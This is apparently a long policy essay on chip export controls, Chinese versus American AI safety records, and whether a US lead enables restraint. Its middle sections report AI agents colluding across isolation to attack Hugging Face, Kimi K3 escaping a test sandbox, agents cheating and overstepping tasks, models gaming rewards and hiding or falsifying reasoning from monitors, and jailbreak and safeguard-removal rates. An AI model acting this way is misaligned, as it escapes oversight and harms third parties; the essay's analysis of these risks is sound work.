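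Model release dates are the hardest evidence to interpret. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The gap between models was often shorter in 2026, even though the gap in chips seems to have grown. 4o4-ai reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was surprised that the closed models' advantage had not grown with their compute. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects closed developers to pull ahead in at least one area, where they can train models directly on user feedback.

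The steady gap could mean that chips matter little, that China would have drawn level by now without the controls, or that smuggling and distillation have cancelled out most of the controls' effect. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Amazon may have put in less effort, but chips alone are evidently not enough to put a company at the frontier.

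China also limits its own chip imports. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, in July 2025, Beijing restricted purchases of it. So even without American controls, Chinese developers might not have had all the chips they wanted.

A rough calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is. The Institute for Progress figure of eight months for a tenfold compute advantage is as long as the whole lead that CAISI measured, so it leaves almost nothing for talent, money or an earlier start. Suppose instead that compute explains only a share *s* of an eight-month lead, and that without controls the American advantage would be twofold, as in the Institute's projection for much larger chip sales. The controls would then account for

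*s* × 8 × log₁₀(10 ÷ 2) ≈ 5.6 × *s* months

The controls have added about five and a half months to the lead if compute explains all of it, and about six weeks if compute explains a quarter. The evidence from executives, training runs and release dates doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth, though the experience of Amazon and Moonshot makes the higher one hard to believe.

### Chips or secrets?

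Closing the gaps in the controls would probably add less to the lead than people expect. Even if *s* is 1, halving China's compute by ending all smuggling and renting would add only 8 × log₁₀(2), or about 2.4 months. Stopping distillation would add about seven months, according to the industry estimate that the Institute for Progress uses. That estimate may be too high, because American developers benefit from a large figure and because Kimi K3.1 Pro has been successful. But even half that figure would be more than the gain from ending smuggling and renting, which fits Gan's finding that slowing copying does more than slowing the follower's own research.

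A government that wanted a longer lead would do well to put as much effort into protecting American models and methods as into restricting chips. That protection is also worth more when a rival lacks the chips to repeat the research easily.

The November rule covers only part of the problem. If smuggled chips are a third of the compute inside China and smuggled and rented chips together are almost half of the total, rented chips make up roughly a fifth. Losing a fifth of its compute would set China back by less than a month on the same conversion:

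8 × log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.8 months

This probably understates the effect on the leading companies, because they have used rented chips for their most important training runs. A company that lost half its training compute would fall back about 2.4 months.

Companies have also gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related data centres, according to Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order.

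Three other things will weaken the rule. Models that finish training before its February deadline for existing operators will keep coming out for some time. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. BIS also now has to track how data centres use their chips for years after delivery, which is harder than stopping a shipment.

Patel and colleagues object that when Chinese developers rented chips in foreign data centres, the United States could see what they were doing and cut them off almost at once, which it will not be able to do with smuggled chips. If the aim is to stop a reckless developer in an emergency, that control may be worth more than an extra month of lead. The United States can keep it under the rule, because BIS can still grant licences case by case and attach conditions. If BIS refuses nearly all of them, more Chinese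 training will move onto chips inside China that Washington cannot switch off.

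## Whether foreign developers are more reckless than American ones

A few extra months of American lead are worth more if Chinese developers would handle powerful AI less carefully than American ones. Anthropic argues that they would, pointing out that few Chinese companies publish safety tests, that a DeepSeek model was easy to prompt into giving harmful help, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused too few dangerous requests.

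These findings concern how careless developers are in testing, confining and releasing their systems, but the hazard also depends on what those systems can do. A company that never tests a weak model may do less harm than one that tests a very strong model and misses something.

Chinese models are some months behind American ones, which lowers the hazard from them today. But a Chinese developer that won the race would have the strongest systems, so the present gap would not make a Chinese victory any safer. Whether it would be more dangerous than an American victory depends on how careful each country's developers would be at the same level of ability.

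### Published tests and Chinese rules

According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

A company may run tests without publishing the results, so counting publications is an imperfect way to measure how careful developers are. Anthropic also gives no comparable count for American developers. Large American developers publish a good deal, but California has required some of this since January 2026, so a comparison would now partly reflect the law. Martha Jones, who leads policy work at the research group Failure-First, objects that American developers mostly evaluate their own systems too.

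Since 2023, China has required security assessments for chatbots that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company keeps a bank of questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. Most of the standard's 31 listed risks involve political content, discrimination, unfair business practices or personal rights. The standard mentions AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons only as a longer-term danger to watch.

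China therefore uses its reviews mainly to address dangers other than catastrophe. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company uses internally and does not offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer could run a dangerous system on its own computers for months without breaking these rules, much as an American developer could under American law.

Chinese work on catastrophic risk has been mostly voluntary, through commitments and frameworks that have no legal force. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a looser set of safety commitments that December. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that covers cyberattacks, deception and AI research that escapes human control.

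The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also tests domestic models and has rated two of them high-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter's author had concluded that CAICT's tests were getting narrower, then realised he had missed its detailed assessments of coding models. Other foreign observers could easily miss Chinese safety work in the same way.

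### How easily do the models give harmful help?

In tests that CAISI published in September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when jailbroken, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. CAISI tried 17 well-known ones and reported the most effective one for each model. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

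Jones accepts that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak but has three objections to the comparison. First, reporting the most effective of 17 jailbreaks shows the worst case rather than a typical one. Second, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers but reached the American models through their developers' services, which can add filters on top of the model. Third, the American models came from companies that spend heavily on safety.

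It is fair to measure the worst case, since a determined criminal will also try several jailbreaks. The filters are a more serious problem, but they probably don't explain most of the gap. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's evaluation, also has public weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the American models' compliance at 5–12%, so if gpt-oss was in the jailbreak test, it did well without a company's filters.

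DeepSeek's own service has not been much safer. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI describes attacking the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro through that service. The model refused every direct harmful request, but low-skilled attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked without changes. DeepSeek could have checked for that with almost no effort, so this is good evidence of carelessness.

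How much worse a Chinese model looks depends on which American models it is compared with. In early 2025 the networking company Cisco used an automatic jailbreaking program to test several models on 50 harmful prompts. According to SecurityWeek, DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the prompts, while OpenAI's o1 let through 26% and the other models, all American, let through between 36% and 96%.

Chinese developers also vary a good deal. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 26.6% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B and 1.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. DeepSeek's models again did badly. CAISI's 94% figure is therefore much better evidence about DeepSeek than about Chinese developers in general.

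The April 2026 study of Kimi K2.5 extends the evidence to a second company. Anthropic calls the study independent, but the researchers included people from Anthropic's fellowship programme, according to a machine-written summary, *Automated draft from LLL*. The summary describes K2.5 as about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the study comes close to comparing models of equal ability. K2.5 refused fewer requests for dangerous material and cooperated more with misuse. It also scored worse on misaligned behaviour, which is relevant to loss of control as well.

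By July 2026, there was a more careful Chinese model to compare. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under the best of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked its agents. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working exploits but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

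CAISI again ran the Chinese models on its own servers and tested the American ones with their public filters on. This method is defensible for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it gets it without the developer's filters, but it is less useful for judging how careful Z.ai is with the service it runs itself.

The Commerce Department runs both CAISI and the chip controls, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said of the 2025 results that "American AI dominates". That is a reason for some caution about CAISI's findings, but its partly favourable report on GLM-5.2 suggests that its testers do not simply produce the results the department wants.

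Two other problems affect tests of both countries' models. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 in August 2026 and found that measures of misalignment and persuasion changed several-fold between two hosting set-ups. It concluded that some refusal scores partly reflect the hosting company's filters. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' ability to recognise when they are being tested rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be for both countries' models.

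### Agents that broke out of tests

A model's refusals show how it responds to people who want to cause harm, but loss of control depends more on what a system does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The most serious known case of such unprompted misbehavior involves an American company.

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted several days. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

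METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together they achieved things none could have done alone. METR's investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Nobody died, and the damage was tiny compared with a catastrophe. But OpenAI had given agents the means to attack outside computers without reliably confining them, and the attack lasted for days, which suggests poor monitoring as well. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

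OpenAI behaved better afterwards. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of records after they noted gaps in the earlier ones. The public knows a lot about this accident partly because the company let outsiders investigate. A similar accident inside a Chinese company, or a less open American one, might never become public, so a count of known incidents would be unfair to the more open companies.

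Other American developers have had similar failures. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

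The known Chinese case is milder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a British cybersecurity test environment and reached the internet by exploiting a mistake in the set-up. The mistake was more the fault of whoever built the environment than of Moonshot. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records no actual harm. Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* notes that similar episodes had already occurred at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

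K3 apparently shares the American models' tendency to use whatever means are available. It may have done less damage because it was less capable, because it had less opportunity, or because the test happened to go differently, and one incident isn't enough to tell which.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating more systematically, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports some in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers attributed the differences between models to training and alignment methods, according to CyberScoop. If that is right, a developer can reduce cheating by training its models differently. But if two models cheat equally often, the more capable one can do more damage by cheating.

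The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in October 2026 and found that it sometimes reached correct answers by cheating and disobeyed instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, allows a direct comparison of American and foreign developers. Gray Swan gives AI agents 25 ordinary tasks and measures how often they cheat. In one task, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design and many of the results. The tracker includes Chinese companies. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026),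 a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, names Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers of the open-weight models tested.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
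| Four open-weight models | Z.ai, Moonshot, Nvidia | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Chinese models fall within the open-weight range. They cheat much more than the best American models and less than the worst. Scores for Google's models alone run from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's country of origin would not help much in predicting how often it cheats.

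The small differences in the table mean little because there were only 25 scenarios. The 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

OpenAI had the best score only months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company may have improved its training since July, or its released models may behave better than the ones it tests internally. Either way, a good score for a public model does not show that its developer can control everything it runs. On this measure, the case for an American advantage is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a domestic rule could hold other American companies to their standard.

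### When anyone can download the model

Leading American and Chinese companies differ most clearly in what they release. The best American models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service the developer controls. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models.

A developer that runs its own model can filter requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this for copies that other people run, and those people can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. A tester reportedly cut Kimi K2.5's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 5% while preserving its main abilities, with about ten hours of work and less than $500 of computing.

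The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, which would make a dangerous release impossible to undo. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise sees a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If they are right, the refusal scores of open models matter much less than they seem to. GLM-5.2 refuses more often than earlier Chinese models, but that would only briefly delay a determined criminal.

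Closed models are not completely safe from misuse either. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, 20 attempts on Astra would succeed at least once about 45% of the time:

1 − 0.971²⁰ ≈ 45%

But the developer can see the attempts and stop them. Nobody can do that when the model is running on the criminal's own computer.

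A follower's open-weight model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a better closed model that refuses, though Kimi K3 shows that either the lack of refusals or the weaker capability could matter more. In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting exploits or cyberattacks. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed model succeeded in seven out of ten. In a harder test of exploiting browser flaws, it never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models averaged 20 out of 41.

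The chance that a request leads to a successful attack is roughly the chance that the model helps multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. As an illustration, suppose the American models' safeguards fail 8% of the time, CAISI's figure from 2025, while K3 always helps:

| Attack | Kimi K3 | Strong American model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company network | 100% × 1/10 = 10% | 8% × 7/10 = 5.6% |
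| Full control through a browser flaw | 100% × 0/41 = 0% | 8% × 20/41 ≈ 3.9% |

K3 is more dangerous for the easier attack and less dangerous for the harder one, even though its safeguards are far worse for both. The 8% comes from different models and a different kind of request, so the comparison supports only the general pattern. The simulated network also had no active defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone gave it access to their network.

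As open-weight models improve, they will probably be able to carry out the harder attack too, which would give criminals a new ability.

Moonshot published K3's weights after the two institutes reported on its safeguards, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The company had already announced the release and may have thought the model was too weak to do much harm. But publishing the weights removed any chance of correcting the safeguards later, so the decision is better evidence of carelessness than most refusal scores.

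American companies publish weights too. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November. Contestants succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against it, compared with 0.3% against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Some of the difference between Chinese and American safety scores therefore comes from comparing open models with closed ones.

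Chinese open-weight releases still give criminals more capable models to download. On Raschka's figures, without those releases the best freely available model would have been about 84 days further behind the closed ones in general ability, assuming no other country's model fell between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. That delay could give hospitals or software companies valuable time to repair weaknesses, but it is a much smaller difference than the one between having dangerous open models and not having them.

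### Misuse abroad, loss of control at home

The evidence that foreign developers are more dangerous is strongest for misuse. The models Chinese companies publish are more capable than those American companies publish, and several recent Chinese models had weak safeguards even before anyone removed them. Slowing these companies would give potential victims more time to prepare. An American safety law would not stop Moonshot from publishing a model, although it could stop Amazon or Nvidia from publishing a similar one some months later.

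Jailbreak scores are almost no help in predicting whether the Chinese government would deliberately misuse AI, because a government can order a company to remove its safeguards or build a special model. Concern about such misuse has to be based on evidence of the government's conduct, such as the surveillance and hacking that Anthropic describes.

The evidence on loss of control currently points more towards American developers. Their systems are more capable, which arguably makes them more dangerous, and their agents have already attacked other companies without being instructed to. Chinese agents show some of the same behaviour, but no comparable attack by them is publicly known.

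It is harder to say which country would be more likely to lose control of a system if both had equally capable ones. Kimi K2.5 scored worse than similar American models on misaligned behaviour, and the Chinese models on Gray Swan's tracker cheated more than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Grok and one of Google's models cheated more than the Chinese models did. In the simple calculation with a leader and a follower, light regulation at home can be the safer choice only if a foreign victory would be more dangerous than an American one. The comparisons so far give some reason to believe that a victory by DeepSeek or Moonshot would be more dangerous than one by OpenAI or Anthropic, but little reason to believe the same holds for every American developer that the current policy leaves free to race.

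## Whether a lead has been used for restraint

A lead over China makes American AI safer only if someone uses part of it to improve safety. American companies held back several models in 2026, which provides some evidence of whether they use their lead this way. Some delays applied to a model's training, some to the company's own use of it, and some only to its public release.

### Two months with Mythos

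In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's leap in hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

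This is close to what supporters of the lead argument have in mind. The head start was valuable because no Chinese company released a comparable model during those two months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have been the first to match Fable 5, came out in October.

But a lead of two months was enough for this, which the United States already had. In May Anthropic cited Mythos to argue for a longer lead, saying that a Chinese laboratory might have built such a model first. That is a reason to want a lead, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would have waited longer if it had a longer one.

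Only the release waited. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February.

### OpenAI's pause and its cancelled model

OpenAI delayed training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to secure its research computers and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued.

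Two weeks is about 15% of a three-month lead, or 6% of an eight-month one. The full delay may have been longer, because OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company described the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's new monitoring also requires continuing use of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the AI activity being monitored.

OpenAI's statement does not mention China, and the pause came within weeks of the release of Kimi K3, when the American lead looked small. The Hugging Face attack therefore explains the timing better than a feeling of being safely ahead. Still, OpenAI might have kept training if a Chinese company had been only two weeks behind.

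Four days before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.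 Jain's reported reasons did not include the lead over China.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better top model, depending on which October date OpenAI had in mind. The company seems to have used the time well, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. But without a score for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the rate improved. A successor was ready seven weeks after the cancellation, so development cannot have stopped for long.

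### Research continues without a release

A company improves its AI by training a model, using it to write code and produce data, and then training a better one. It can keep doing this without releasing the model, though it would lose revenue and what it would learn from users.

Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks. Staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 may not be a case of restraint. But it shows that a company can make heavy use of a model without releasing it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled covers the months when the company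 was withholding Mythos.

Withholding models could even speed up research, because it would free chips that now serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an extreme case in which American companies stop serving customers altogether and move those chips to capability research. The takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to 14.6, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. Companies would be unlikely to go that far, because they need revenue from customers.

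Holding back a release reduces misuse, since criminals cannot jailbreak a model without access to it. It also keeps Chinese developers from training on the model's answers. A company that withholds its best model may therefore be extending the lead rather than giving any of it up. It could also still lose control of the model internally.

### Employees who doubt their own models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The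 sources also said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

The sources described two causes: more capable models get better at gaming the rewards used in training, and they are becoming harder to monitor. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it.

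Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would do little to prevent loss of control, because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied with much the same point, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply is more significant because it describes a delay to training, though Mills does not report how long the delay lasted.

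The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common the doubts are. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has expressed similar doubts under his own name. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

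### The race that chip controls leave in place

Pachocki says OpenAI continues to direct its research towards self-improving AI because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he does not think greatly speeding up such research, especially in the short term, is the right choice for the research community as a whole.

OpenAI's closest competitors for that position are American. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI advertised that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described a race between the two companies, according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

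An American competitor can also take the business that a more cautious company gives up. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its demands. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The dispute was over military use of AI rather than the pace of development, but a company that slowed down could lose business in the same way.

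Gan's paper on prizes works out how strong this pressure could be. It leaves out foreign rivals, so it describes the pressure that would remain if chip controls worked perfectly. In its model, three American labs each choose how much compute to put into capability research. A lab that goes slower gives safety research more time and lowers the danger to everyone, but it earns income later and is less likely to win commercial leadership.

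A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle for a racing lab = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later income. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. With Gan's figures,

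3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

The first part is multiplied by three because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The second part is the fear of losing to the other labs. If one rule slowed all three together, none would fall behind, and the hurdle would be *r*, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore demands about 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the three would if they decided together.

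| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
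| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The table gives a rough test of the claim that denying rivals chips relieves pressure on American companies. Suppose a Chinese developer counted as a fourth equal competitor, which overstates its position, since it is months behind and has fewer chips. Removing it would lower the risk from 81% to 75%. A common rule for the remaining three would lower the risk much further, to 47%, even if the rule could delay them by only 12 months.

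A lead matters a great deal in this model once such a rule exists. With a real foreign rival, American labs could not take 69 months, and the lead helps determine how long they can delay. Without the rule, they finish in 18 months no matter how far behind China is.

One lab's caution can't replace a rule that applies to all of them. If one of the three labs cut its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, which is still a large reduction for one lab to achieve. But by Gan's formula, that lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%, which few boards would accept.

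These results don't prove that real companies hurry because of commercial rivalry. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the strength of the rivalry to produce that figure. The importance of rivalry also depends on how dangerous AI is. Removing the rivalry alone closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule when racing carries a 75% risk, but 69% when the risk is 25%. Both shares are much smaller if the labs already count all the danger their own research creates. The labs in the model also never stop because an accident has frightened them, whereas OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

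According to Gan's summary, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, models an industry with a fixed pool of resources and finds that dividing it among more companies shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, each new lab brings its own compute, and more labs still mean more risk.

The domestic race in Gan's model would also end if every lab published its capability findings at once, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But publication would give those findings to Chinese developers too. A government that wants American companies to guard their secrets from China can't use this remedy, so it depends more on a common rule.

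On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the work. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan therefore expects it to leave the race unchanged, though the audits could lower risk by increasing safety work. If every lab used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk in his model would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would race harder.

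### Antitrust law

Companies that wanted to agree on a slowdown would face a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement existed, and public statements alone may not be enough. But even a weak lawsuit gives lawyers a reason to keep their company out of talks about the pace of development.

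Antitrust law leaves labs some room to cooperate. Justice Department guidance that Gan cites puts qualifying joint ventures and work on technical standards under the "rule of reason", so a court weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared method for testing models would be easier to defend under that test than an agreement to delay the next model. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

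Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty. Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, and they could obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves. Antitrust is therefore a stronger objection to relying on voluntary restraint than to regulation. A government that leaves restraint to the companies without giving their talks legal protection makes it hard for them to slow down together.

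On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI says that its own pause hurt it competitively and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or what evidence a company would need to pass it.

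### Promises that depend on competitors

The safety policies of the three leading American developers all make some allowance for what competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as The Rundown AI notes. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones, on the grounds that some precautions do society little good if only one company takes them.

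In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and promised instead to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, according to *Time*. This promise comes closest to the argument made by defenders of chip denial, because it would make a lead a condition for restraint.

But none of these clauses distinguishes between American and foreign competitors. Even if chip controls put Anthropic two years ahead of Moonshot, Anthropic's condition would not be met if OpenAI caught up. OpenAI's clause could apply to a careless release by another American company as easily as to one by a Chinese company.

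The clauses allow a company to lower its standards but don't require it to. In July, Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3, whose safeguards did nothing to stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. OpenAI could have cited that as a reason to relax its controls, but it tightened them in August. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for leaving their commitments voluntary. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn those commitments into law.

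### What Washington has done with the lead

Companies struggle to use a lead for restraint, but a government could do so by promising stricter domestic rules once the lead was secure. No federal order or statute appears to make that promise or to specify how long the lead must be before such rules would begin.

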